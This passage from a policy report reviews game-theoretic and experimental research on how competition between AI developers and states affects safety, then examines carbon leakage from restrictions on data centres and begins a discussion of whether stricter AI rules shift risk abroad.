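- Its AI becomes 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster. This matters to the team in the cases where it would have won anyway, so the average loss is 0.01/*n*.

Teams cut safety until the gain no longer exceeds the loss, which happens at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 1 and maximum enmity, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%. A team with more rivals expects to win less often, so it has less to lose by making its own AI dangerous. If enmity fell to 0.5, the risk would be 60% with five teams and zero with two.

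### What the teams know about each other

A team that knows its own capability can adjust its level of safety to match, so strong teams can be more cautious, while weak ones take more risks. If everyone's capability is public, the risk depends on the gap between the best two teams. The leader chooses the highest level of safety at which the follower has nothing to gain by reducing its own safety to overtake it. That level equals the gap divided by *e*.

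For example, if the gap is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses safety 0.6. To overtake the leader, the follower would have to reduce its own safety below 0.3, so winning would be worth less than 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the follower does not try to overtake.

The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster when μ = 2:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
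|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No capabilities** | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| **Only its own** | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| **Everyone's** | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In every column, the risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own, because a team that doesn't know whether it is ahead can't tell whether a gamble is worthwhile. The risk can be higher when each team knows only its own capability than when all capabilities are public. With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity at 0.5, it is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if all are public.

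Adding teams can reduce the risk. When μ is 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is about 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. This is because only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

Nobody knows the values of μ and *e* for AI, so these percentages are not forecasts. In the model, each team makes one decision and the contest ends when one team wins, whereas AI developers release many systems and often overtake each other.

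### The gap between leader and follower

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a closer race is always more dangerous when capabilities are public. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper about races between two states, reaches a different result by allowing states to wait and learn. In each period, a state can use the technology or hold off. A state that uses it can choose the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker one it understands better. The most powerful version gives the state a better chance of winning but is also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that has fully mastered the technology can use it without risk.

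According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, whether the race becomes more dangerous when the follower catches up with the leader depends on how hostile the states are and how capable the follower is. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the follower's technology is too weak to give it much chance of winning, it avoids the risky technology unless it catches up, so catching up increases the danger. But if enmity is high and the follower is fairly capable, it may gamble on a version it doesn't understand because it expects to lose otherwise. Catching up then reduces the shared risk, because the follower no longer needs the gamble to have a good chance of winning.

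China's lag of several months behind the United States could be safer or more dangerous than a tie, depending on how the Chinese government views American leadership in AI. If it saw that leadership as a commercial setback, it would have little reason to use systems it didn't understand. It might take that risk if it expected permanent American domination, and a policy that widened the gap could make it more willing to do so.

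Stafford and colleagues also find that safer technology can lead to more disasters, because states may respond by taking risks they previously avoided. In one example, with enmity at 0.3, both states always use the most powerful version if it carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster per use. Above about 20%, they can settle on a more cautious pattern, in which neither uses the technology while one is ahead, and both use a weaker version if they draw level. Reducing the danger from 21% to 16% could therefore increase the total risk. Further improvements would lower it again, so the result supports combining safety research with limits on use rather than avoiding the research.

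### How luck and information change the risk

The team with the highest score always wins in *Racing to the Precipice*, but real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the states' scores, again capability minus safety, the first state wins with probability

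exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)]

The number *m* is the race's decisiveness, or how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins about 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6, and over 99% if *m* is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state has more reason to give up safety for a little extra performance when it greatly improves the odds.

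Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the first atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so it was unclear how much extra effort would help. American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the US government to forecast how long the work would take. Spending on the project reached 0.4% of American GDP by 1944. The physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, and the United States went ahead with the first test in 1945, though some of those colleagues worried until it was over. The example fits the model, but the United States had entered the war in December 1941, which may explain much of the extra spending and secrecy.

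Information about a rival can raise or lower the risk. States that learn they are far apart may compete less, while those that learn they are close may cut safety to win. In an example with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when *m*, which measures how decisive the race is, is above 6. In less decisive races, public information is safer because a state that learns its rival is close still gains little by cutting safety.

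They compare these predictions with four historical cases:

- **A small gap that both sides could see.** The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 led President Eisenhower to give the American satellite programme higher priority. The United States launched its own satellite four months later.
- **A small gap hidden by secrecy.** South Africa built its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without prompting its rivals to race.
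- **A large gap that both sides could see.** Argentina and Brazil had the skills to build nuclear weapons but knew they were far behind the existing nuclear powers, and did not race to catch up.
- **A large gap that one side imagined.** In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built up its own. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

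The cases illustrate the model but do not test it, because there is only one for each combination. The missile race also fits the model badly after 1961. Under the model, a state with a large, known lead should compete less, but the United States kept building missiles and had more than 1,000 by 1965. A larger arsenal also doesn't show that the missiles were built less safely.

Governments that publish the results of AI tests would therefore lower the risk in some races and raise it in others. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one, as many new AI models are. But a small lead may not bring a lasting advantage, and Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that decisiveness is hard to measure.

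In a version of the model where the loser's work can also cause harm, for example because both states run dangerous tests, each state cuts its own safety further, because its caution protects it from only part of the danger. This version describes AI better than one in which only the winner can cause a disaster. For instance, the damage from the break-in at Hugging Face did not depend on OpenAI having won any race.

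### Dangers from speed itself

A race may be dangerous even if nobody neglects safety. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that faster development of military AI would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and that weaker nuclear powers might let AI make launch decisions because they feared losing ground. Analysts can count missiles and planes, but AI capabilities are difficult to compare, so two governments might both go to war expecting to win. Several nuclear powers have promised to keep humans in control of launches, though Rendall and colleagues doubt that all would do so.

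This argument describes what could happen and does not measure what competition has done. Fear of such dangers could also discourage racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

### More competitors

Most models of races between states have only two players, which makes them a poor guide to multipolar development. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) analyzes a race among more than two competitors, though they are companies. Each company divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first to AGI, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI.

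Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing the same resources among more companies makes the industry faster and AGI more dangerous when it arrives. To illustrate with invented numbers, a single company with 100 units of resources might spend 40 on speed and 60 on safety. Ten companies with 10 units each might spend 7 on speed and 3 on safety. The industry's spending on speed would rise from 40 to 70, but the first company to build AGI would have spent only 3 on safety, compared with 60 for the single company.

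Beyond a critical market size, companies race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. This can be rational if dropping out would not protect them from a catastrophe caused by a rival. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it raises the risk of catastrophe on one side of the critical size and lowers it on the other. A subsidy that lowers the risk in one market could therefore raise it in another.

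The result only partly applies to states. A government that joins the competition usually adds new money, as the EU plans to do with its gigafactories, rather than taking a share of what others already spend. The supply of chips is closer to fixed, though, because TSMC can't expand quickly, so some of the chips Europe buys would otherwise have gone to developers elsewhere.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can help in some circumstances. States can't merge as companies do, but they can pool their projects. If several small states did so, there would be fewer competitors, but their joint project might be strong enough to challenge the leaders.

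### What cheaper compute does to safety

Many of the industrial policies described above make compute cheaper, at least for some developers. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask whether this makes AI safer. Developers in their model buy compute at a price *r* and divide it between performance and safety. If *X*ₚ is the compute a developer uses for performance and *X*ₛ the compute it uses for safety, then

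performance *p* = *B* · *X*ₚ^β

safety odds *s* = *A* · *X*ₛ^α · *p*^(−θ)

*A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work. The exponents α and β measure how strongly safety and performance, respectively, respond to compute. The exponent θ is the safety tax, which is positive when more powerful systems are harder to make safe and negative when performance and safety improve together. It might be negative for self-driving cars, because customers are unlikely to buy a car that lacks either.

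The odds *s* are the chance that a developer avoids causing a disaster divided by the chance that it causes one. The chance of avoiding it is therefore *s*/(1 + *s*), so odds of 9 to 1 mean a 90% chance. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, so the chance that none happens, σ, is the product of every developer's chance of avoiding one.

A developer's chance of winning, *q*, is its share of total performance. If one developer has performance 6 and the other 4, the first wins 60% of the time. The winner gets 1 if there is no disaster, while a disaster costs each developer *d*. The expected payoff is therefore

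*u* = σ*q* − (1 − σ)*d* − *r*(*X*ₛ + *X*ₚ)

Each developer chooses how much compute to buy and how to divide it, given what the others do. For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that dearer compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if

θ > α/β

To see why, suppose α and β are both 0.5, so α/β is 1, and two developers each start with safety odds of 9 to 1. Both then get four times as much compute for safety and for performance. The extra safety work doubles the odds, because 4^0.5 is 2. Performance also doubles, which divides the odds by 2^θ. The odds therefore fall to 4.5 to 1 if θ is 2, but rise to about 12.7 to 1 if θ is 0.5.

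| θ | Odds after quadrupling compute | Chance that one developer avoids disaster | Chance that both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 12.7 to 1 | 93% | 86% |
| **1** | 9 to 1 | 90% | 81% |
| **2** | 4.5 to 1 | 82% | 67% |

The chance that both avoid disaster was initially 81%. These figures show only the effect of scaling up, not an equilibrium, because developers facing a lower price would also change how they divide their compute.

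Slower development is therefore not always safer in this model. Higher prices lower the risk if θ is above α/β, because they reduce performance by more than they hurt safety work. If θ is below α/β, the risk rises, because developers cut safety work that would have more than offset the danger of better performance.

There is little evidence about which case describes AI. Jensen and colleagues suggest that cheaper compute might sometimes increase safety. They cite research from 2022 in which language models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improved with size at similar rates. But that research tested how chatbots answered people, and it may not apply to models with hacking abilities like those of Mythos.

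### Subsidising one competitor

Governments usually subsidise only their own developers. In the model, a small subsidy to one of two equal developers can increase the risk, unless θ is low. The subsidised developer buys more compute and improves its performance faster than its safety, much as both developers would if the price of compute fell for everyone.

A very large subsidy has the opposite effect. Once the other developer has almost no chance of winning, the subsidised one no longer needs to put performance first and can spend its cheap compute on safety. As the price it pays for compute approaches zero, the chance of avoiding disaster approaches 100%.

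This seems to support one country aiming for an overwhelming lead, but only under the model's assumption, which Jensen and colleagues point out, that developers value performance solely because it helps them win. Real governments want better AI for their economies and armed forces even without a rival, so a state that was far ahead might keep using its compute to improve performance. The United States already has most of the world's AI compute, and its companies still compete hard with each other. Rivals could also respond with their own subsidies, which would make compute cheaper for everyone without giving anyone a decisive lead.

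If one developer is better than the other at turning compute into performance, the safest subsidy depends on θ. When θ is high, subsidizing the stronger developer is safer than subsidizing the weaker one, because it widens the gap and relieves the pressure on the leader. When θ is very high, subsidizing neither is safer unless the subsidy would be overwhelming. When θ is low, widening the gap can be harmful because it pushes the weaker developer to cut corners on safety.

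The model gives only conditional support to an argument sometimes made for racing, that the more careful country should win. Jensen and colleagues first define a careful developer as one that believes safety is difficult to achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping this developer is better than helping its rival when their beliefs differ enough. If their beliefs differ only slightly, helping the careful developer can make a disaster more likely.

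The result changes if the more careful developer is the one that fears a disaster more. It is then often safer to subsidise the less careful developer, because this gives it a comfortable lead and the careful one won't sacrifice much safety to catch up. Subsidising the careful developer frightens its rival into cutting corners, and the careful developer may not be able to make up for that.

All these findings come from computer calculations for selected parameter values, not from mathematical proofs. They show that simple rules such as "help the safer side" can fail, but not which country's subsidies are making AI more or less safe today.

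### How people behave in a race game

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han studied how people behave in a race, whereas models assume that competitors calculate their best choices. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, safe development moved a player forward by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The first section used this experiment's payoffs to show when an agreement becomes worthwhile.

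The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points but could lose everything. The chance of losing everything was a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

The results did not support the main predictions, which the researchers had registered in advance. They had expected people to choose safe development more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. People's general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

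Fernández Domingos and Han also looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 participants. The clearest was that people responded to their opponent's last move. For players who were level with their opponent and had just played safely, the odds of choosing unsafe development next were roughly 80% higher if the opponent had just chosen unsafe development.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had just chosen safe development, the odds of an unsafe choice were about a quarter lower for each step a player was ahead. This difference was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The pattern also reversed when the player had just made an unsafe choice. The researchers had not predicted these results, so a new experiment would need to confirm them.

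Adding more players has no clear effect either, at least when the players are AI models. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), models played a version of the game in groups of up to five. Unsafe choices did not rise steadily with group size, and behavior varied between models. A model could recall the rules well and still lose track of the race, so its choices may not reflect any strategy.

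Even the human experiment is weak evidence about states. Its participants were individuals making quick decisions for small rewards, without the advisers, intelligence services, elections and military commitments that governments have. They could see their opponent's moves and progress exactly, but couldn't negotiate, impose sanctions or set up inspections. More importantly, unsafe players risked only their own winnings, while a reckless state can harm countries that had no part in its decision. The experiment did not test whether people become more careful when others would share the damage.

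## Carbon leakage and the emissions of data centres

Carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it enters the atmosphere. If a government refuses permission for a data centre and the developer builds it abroad, emissions at home are lower than they would have been, but total emissions may fall, stay the same or rise. Economists call the increase abroad carbon leakage and have studied it mainly in industries such as steel, cement and electricity. Because researchers can count carbon dioxide in tonnes, carbon leakage is easier to measure than risk leakage, in which one country's restraint increases the AI risk from other countries' development.

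### The leakage rate

The size of the problem is usually given as a rate:

leakage rate = increase in emissions abroad ÷ reduction in emissions at home

The leakage rate is the rise in emissions elsewhere divided by the cut at home, both measured against what would have happened without the restriction. In an example from Resources for the Future's *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse*, a country cuts its emissions by 100 tonnes and emissions elsewhere rise by 95. The leakage rate is 95%, and global emissions fall by only 5 tonnes. At a rate of 20% or 30%, most of the reduction remains. Above 100%, the restriction increases global emissions, and a negative rate means that emissions fall abroad as well.

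Production can move abroad without raising total emissions. If a factory moves to a country with cleaner electricity, the first country loses jobs and investment, but emissions may fall overall. Resources for the Future warns that governments often treat economic losses and climate harm as the same problem, because this gives them an environmental argument for protecting their own industries. The distinction matters a great deal for data centres, because their emissions depend mostly on how the local grid produces electricity.

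### How a restriction changes emissions abroad

Most of the evidence on carbon leakage comes from emissions trading systems, in which a government caps total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) counts 38 such systems in 2025, covering about 23% of global greenhouse gas emissions.

A carbon price can increase emissions elsewhere even if no company moves. Companies that pay it may lose sales to foreign competitors that don't, so foreign factories produce more. When companies in the regulated country burn less coal, oil and gas, world prices for these fuels fall, and buyers in other countries burn more. Relocation is the most visible channel, and it usually means that a company keeps its old factory and builds the next one abroad.

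A carbon price can also lower emissions abroad, because it encourages companies to develop ways of using less energy, which foreign companies may then adopt. In Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama, companies under local trading systems also cut emissions at sites that the rules did not cover. A carbon price also affects incomes, and therefore how much people buy, but researchers disagree about whether this raises or lowers emissions abroad.

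The same channels apply when a government blocks a data centre. The developer may build it in another country, or customers may buy computing from existing foreign data centres. If the blocked site would have run on gas, slightly more gas is left for everyone else. But a strict efficiency rule might lead to better cooling systems that data centres elsewhere also use.

Subsidies can also move investment. After the United States introduced generous tax credits for clean industry in the Inflation Reduction Act, several European companies suggested they would do better to invest there. In this case, a climate policy attracted low-carbon investment from abroad rather than driving polluting production away.

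### Estimates from models and from real carbon prices

Chen and colleagues found leakage rates from −8.25% to 90% across 25 model studies, with an average of about 27%. At the average rate, a country that cuts its emissions by 100 tonnes raises emissions abroad by 27 tonnes, so global emissions fall by 73 tonnes.

The leakage rate depends strongly on how many countries take part. The estimated rate falls by about 4.7 percentage points for every additional 10% of global emissions that a system covers. In one model, leakage through lost competitiveness drops from 28% to 3% if China joins the EU's efforts. The carbon price makes almost no difference to the estimates.

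Studies of what happened after governments introduced carbon prices find less leakage, and only in some places. Chen and colleagues combined the results of several groups of studies:

- **International trade.** Three studies, with 13 estimates between them, show no statistically significant effect.
- **Transfers within companies.** Four studies show no significant shift of emissions to a company's unregulated sites overall, although there is evidence of such shifts in China.
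- **Electricity trade between US states.** The combined effect is not significant either, but coal-fired generation outside the regulated states rose slightly. Power companies also imported more electricity from gas-fired plants in neighbouring states, which can lower total emissions if the gas replaces coal.
- **Investment.** Four studies show a significant shift of investment away from regulated regions. Two of them concern China's pilot systems, where the average carbon price was only about $5 a tonne.

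These results are not leakage rates, so they cannot be compared directly with the 27% from the models. A study that counts new foreign subsidiaries, for instance, shows where companies invested but not how much those subsidiaries emitted.

The models may give higher leakage estimates because they cover the whole economy and change only the carbon price, while studies of real policies examine one channel at a time and have to separate the effect of the price from those of recessions, fuel costs and foreign demand. Many of the real policies were also weak. In the early years of the EU system, governments gave free permits to the industries most likely to leave, so the absence of leakage in those years is little evidence of what would happen under a strict policy. But models can also underestimate leakage, since many do not let capital move between countries and so omit the investment shifts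 that other researchers have observed.

Investment is probably the most important channel for carbon leakage from data centres. A finished data centre is expensive to move, but before construction starts, its owner can choose almost any country. Companies are now planning so many new sites that even a small change in where they build could have a large effect on emissions.

### The German study of AI

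In June 2025, the German Environment Agency published *Carbon leakage in AI-driven data center growth?* (Schmid, Coroamă et al., 2025), which it describes as the first assessment of carbon leakage from AI. The report examines whether emissions trading, especially in the EU, could push AI computing towards countries with dirtier electricity. It draws on company reports, published estimates and expert interviews, because no country publishes figures for AI's electricity use.

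The paper first estimated AI's worldwide electricity use by taking the median of several forecasts. The forecasts ranged from 30 to 74 terawatt-hours (TWh) for 2024 and from 143 to 493 TWh for 2028. The median for 2028, 304 TWh, would be about 1% of the world's electricity.

Training an AI model is usually easier to move to an existing data centre in another country than inference (running the finished model for its users), because nobody needs an immediate answer during training. Most inference could also run far from its users. A conversation can still feel natural with a delay of about 300 milliseconds, and in an early test, a video connection 27,000 kilometres long stayed within that limit. Self-driving cars and some medical uses need faster responses, and privacy laws prevent some data from leaving a country.

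| | 2024 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| **Electricity used by AI** | 43 TWh | 304 TWh |
| **Share used for training** | 50% | 30% |
| **Share of training that could move** | 60% | 50% |
| **Share of inference that could move** | 40% | 35% |
| **Computing that could move, if there were room elsewhere** | 21.5 TWh | 138 TWh |
| **Spare capacity in data centres** | 8.6 TWh | 60.8 TWh |
| **Most that could actually move** | 8.6 TWh | 60.8 TWh |

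The 138 TWh figure appears to be a mistake. The assumptions in the table give about 120 TWh, and 138 comes from swapping the shares for training and inference. The final estimate stays the same because spare capacity sets the limit. Experts told Schmid and colleagues that AI chips were in use at least 80% of the time, so the calculation allows at most a fifth of AI's electricity use to move.

These figures are upper limits on moving work between existing data centres, not forecasts of leakage. Schmid and colleagues expect leakage from carbon pricing to be moderate, because companies currently care more about getting enough computing capacity than saving on electricity. Data-centre operators can also pass higher costs on to customers. One expert said even the European energy crisis of 2022 and 2023 had not caused major moves to rented data centres outside Europe.

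In Germany, increases in the carbon price between 2018 and 2021 accounted for an estimated €220 million, or 11%, of the €2 billion that data centres paid for electricity in 2022. Electricity is at most a third of the cost of owning and running a data centre, so the increases added no more than about 4% to the total. At American industrial prices, the same electricity would have cost €1.25 billion less, or €750 million, so cheaper power would have given a company a much stronger reason to leave Germany than the carbon price.

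Schmid and colleagues consider carbon leakage through new investment more plausible in the long run than it is today, for three reasons. If AI companies start competing mainly on cost, electricity prices will matter more to them. If they build too many data centres, there will be more spare capacity for work from other countries. And if some countries are slow to replace fossil fuels, moving work to them will continue to cause high emissions.

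The study has considerable limits. The shares of training and inference that could move are assumptions, because there was no research to base them on. The study also covers only the cost of emissions trading. Its conclusion does not extend to a government that refuses to allow data centres at all, because a developer that can absorb a 4% increase in costs still cannot stay without a permit.

Estimates of where AI computing takes place are also rough. Schmid and colleagues assumed that AI is spread across countries in the same way as other large data centres, which puts 42% of it in the United States. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer inventory of individual sites and puts 67% of identified AI capacity there. It projects that emissions will rise from 20.4 million tonnes in 2024 to 68.7 million in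 2030 under current policies. Schmid and colleagues' projection is higher, at about 118 million tonnes in 2028 for just the 20 countries with the highest AI emissions. The gap is partly because Schmid and colleagues assumed no improvement in electricity grids after 2024, and the newer inventory may miss AI sites that companies have not disclosed.

### When moving a data centre raises total emissions

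A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876 gigawatt-hours of electricity (100 MW × 8,760 hours). Suppose a government blocks it on a grid that emits 100 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, and the developer builds it abroad on a grid that emits 600 grams. The restriction prevents 87,600 tonnes of emissions a year at home and adds 525,600 tonnes abroad, so the leakage rate (the increase abroad divided by the reduction at home) is 600%.

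This assumes that the whole data centre moves. If a government blocks many data centres, some may move while developers abandon the rest. The leakage rate is then

share that moves × (emissions per kWh abroad ÷ emissions per kWh at home)

With these two grids, total emissions fall if less than one sixth of the capacity moves. If a tenth moves, the leakage rate is 60%.

Real grids give very different results. The table uses 2024 averages from Schmid and colleagues, except for France and Poland, whose figures come from Xie and colleagues and include other greenhouse gases.

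| Blocked in | Rebuilt in | Prevented at home (thousand tonnes a year) | Added abroad (thousand tonnes a year) | Leakage rate if all of it moves | Total emissions fall if the share that moves is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Singapore (471 g/kWh)** | Malaysia (606) | 413 | 531 | 129% | below 78% |
| **Ireland (291)** | United States (369) | 255 | 323 | 127% | below 79% |
| **France (43)** | Poland (554) | 38 | 485 | 1,288% | below 8% |
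| **United States (369)** | Canada (170) | 323 | 149 | 46% | any share |

Restricting data centres is therefore most likely to increase total emissions in countries with clean electricity, and the risk grows as a country's grid gets cleaner. Xie and colleagues report that, over the past decade, emissions per kilowatt-hour fell from 419 to 124 grams in the United Kingdom and from 779 to 710 grams in India. Moving a data centre from the United Kingdom to India would have had a leakage rate of 186% at the start of that period and 573% at the end, even though India's electricity had become cleaner.

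The French and Polish figures need a further correction because both countries belong to the EU's emissions trading system. Power stations that supply a new data centre in Poland need permits from a limited shared supply, so other power stations or factories may have to emit less. The EU can change the number of permits, which makes the effect uncertain, but total emissions would probably rise by much less than the table suggests.

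Average figures can also be misleading because the extra electricity a new data centre needs does not come from the grid's average mix of sources. If a country's hydroelectric dams already run at full capacity, its grid may have to meet the extra demand with gas. The more accurate measure is marginal emissions, the change in the whole grid's emissions when demand rises slightly at one location. *Locational Marginal Emissions for Carbon-Aware Data Center Operations in Large-Scale Power Grids* (2025) cites research in which adjusting data centres' demand made little difference to emissions or increased them.

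A growing number of data centres generate their own electricity from gas rather than rely on the grid, because new transmission lines can take four to eight years to build in rich countries. These sites can cause high emissions even in countries with clean grids. In a scenario where grids are on course for net zero emissions by 2050, Xie and colleagues find that on-site generation in the United States adds more emissions in 2030 than all AI data centres outside the country produce.

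### Whether limits on data centres have moved them elsewhere

Singapore looks like the clearest case of displacement. The government stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and began to allow a limited number again in 2022. Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, is close enough to serve the same customers, and it then became one of the fastest-growing data-centre markets in Southeast Asia.

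But Johor also had cheaper land and electricity, and the AI boom began after Singapore had eased its pause, so developers would have built some of these data centres there anyway. Schmid and colleagues list pauses in Singapore, Ireland, the Netherlands and other countries but say only that such measures "may spark" relocation. To show that they did, researchers would need to follow projects that a government had blocked, or compare Johor with similar places that had no restricted neighbour. Without such evidence, the share that moved could be above or below the 78% at which total emissions start to rise.

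The effect of restrictions around Dublin is even harder to establish. In the early 2020s Ireland's grid operator stopped offering connections to most new data centres in the area. A company turned away might have built elsewhere in Ireland, in another European country or in the United States, or abandoned the project. If it went to Germany, where the carbon intensity of electricity is 381 g/kWh, the leakage rate would be 131%. In Sweden, at 7 g/kWh, it would be about 2%. Counting the projects that Dublin lost would therefore not be enough to tell whether emissions rose.

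Local governments in the United States have introduced so many pauses on data centre construction that they might seem to provide a good test of carbon leakage. In most states, at least one city or county has moved to pause construction (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). La Nación's *California cities pull the plug on data centers* reports that in October 2026 Oakland approved a 45-day pause and San Francisco a similar one.

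Local pauses on data centres in the United States have so far stopped very little. The research firm SemiAnalysis checked individual projects against more than 300 pauses and found only three likely to be delayed, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The three projects total about 2.3 gigawatts, compared with the 38 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis expects to come online in 2027. Most pauses only stop new applications, so they do not affect projects that already have approval. Michigan has 45 pauses but almost no planned data centres in the places they cover. Brownsville, Texas, had removed the site of a planned SpaceX data centre from its territory, so the city's pause did not apply to it.

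Even the delayed projects do not necessarily show leakage. A Pennsylvania township adopted a pause before the developer NorthPoint had applied for approval, but NorthPoint is still trying to build on the same site and now expects a decision next year. Archie Hall, a journalist at *The Economist* who visited Michigan and Ohio, suspects that pauses affect where companies build more than whether they build, though Tom's Hardware presents this as a guess.

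A statewide pause would be harder for developers to avoid. The governor of Texas has told the state's environmental regulator not to issue permits for data centres, and a law firm expects the pause to last until mid-December. SemiAnalysis did not include it in its figure of 2.3 gigawatts. If the pause lasts longer, researchers could see whether developers wait, choose another state or leave the country.

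Long waits for a grid connection can have the same effect as a pause, though no government intends them to. Developers wait five to seven years in Northern Virginia, and some in the United Kingdom wait more than ten. *Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) models a world in which developers build wherever energy, water, land and internet connections are favourable and send the computing work there. In this scenario, more than 95% of delayed capacity could come online in 2030, and emissions would be 38% lower than if countries expanded their own grids.

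The 38% figure comes from comparing two ways of building data centres, so it does not show that moving them is better for the climate than leaving some unbuilt. The model also assumes that sites are chosen for the world as a whole, while real companies choose for themselves and often pick places with dirty electricity. *CATS* (2026) finds that neither old nor new American data centres are concentrated on low-carbon grids. The grids around two of the largest new AI sites, in Abilene, Texas, and Memphis, Tennessee, emit about 500 and 530 g/kWh.

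### Why border charges fit computing badly

A border carbon charge makes importers pay for the emissions caused by producing a good abroad. The EU's version, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, covers products such as steel and cement. Suppose making a tonne of foreign steel emitted 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide and an EU permit to emit one tonne cost €80. The importer would owe €160, minus any carbon price the producer had paid at home, so moving production abroad would no longer avoid the cost. In the models that Chen and colleagues reviewed, border charges reduce the leakage rate by about 8 percentage points, which would bring the average from 27% to 19%.

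The EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism does not cover AI computing because it applies to goods and electricity, not services. A data centre in the EU pays for carbon through its electricity bill, while a European company that uses a data centre in Virginia pays no EU carbon price. The schemes some EU countries use to compensate manufacturers for higher electricity costs also exclude data centres.

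Schmid and colleagues suggest extending the border charge to AI services but acknowledge that it would be hard to enforce. Steel comes from a particular factory and has a weight that customs officers can check, whereas a chatbot's answer might come from any of several data centres, and the company can switch between them without the customer noticing.

Training is even harder to charge for, because a company trains a model once and can then copy it without limit. Training a model with 50 gigawatt-hours of average American electricity would cause about 18,450 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, and the full charge at €80 a tonne would be about €1.5 million. If a fifth of the model's users lived in the EU, regulators would have to decide whether the developer owed the full amount or only €300,000. With an open-weight model, they would also have to decide whether every European company that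 downloaded a copy should pay.

Companies could reduce the charge without reducing emissions. An AI company with data centres in Canada and India could serve its European customers from Canada, where electricity is much cleaner, and everyone else from India. Resources for the Future calls this "reshuffling". The EU could prevent it by basing the charge on a company's average emissions, but a cleaner data centre would then lower the company's bill by less.

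A border charge would also be too small to offset the advantage of cheap foreign electricity. At €80 a tonne, it would add about €30 per megawatt-hour to computing on the average American grid. In the German study's example from 2022, the difference between German and American electricity prices works out at nearly €190 per megawatt-hour. Schmid and colleagues also recommend that more countries adopt similar carbon prices, which would reduce the incentive to move without requiring anyone to trace which power station supplied a given computing service.

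## Whether stricter rules at home move AI development and its risk abroad

A safety rule, like a limit on data centres, may push AI work abroad. If the work continues there under looser rules, the country that adopted the rule has lost part of an industry and may be no safer. Risk leakage includes only the extra risk abroad that the country's restraint causes, since foreign developers would make some progress anyway.

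### Relocation, replacement and coincidence

A company engages in regulatory arbitrage when it moves an activity to a country with looser rules to avoid stricter ones. Replacement happens when the company does less and a foreign rival does more as a result, for example by hiring the company's engineers or buying the chips the company no longer needs. If the rival would have expanded anyway, its expansion is not replacement.

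Suppose a new rule leads companies in one country to cancel training runs that would have used 100 units of compute, and foreign training rises by 90 units over the next year. Of those 90 units, 30 come from companies that moved their runs abroad, 20 from rivals that bought the spare chips, and 40 from projects that would have gone ahead anyway. The rule caused only 50 units of the increase, so the leakage rate for compute is 50% rather than 90%.

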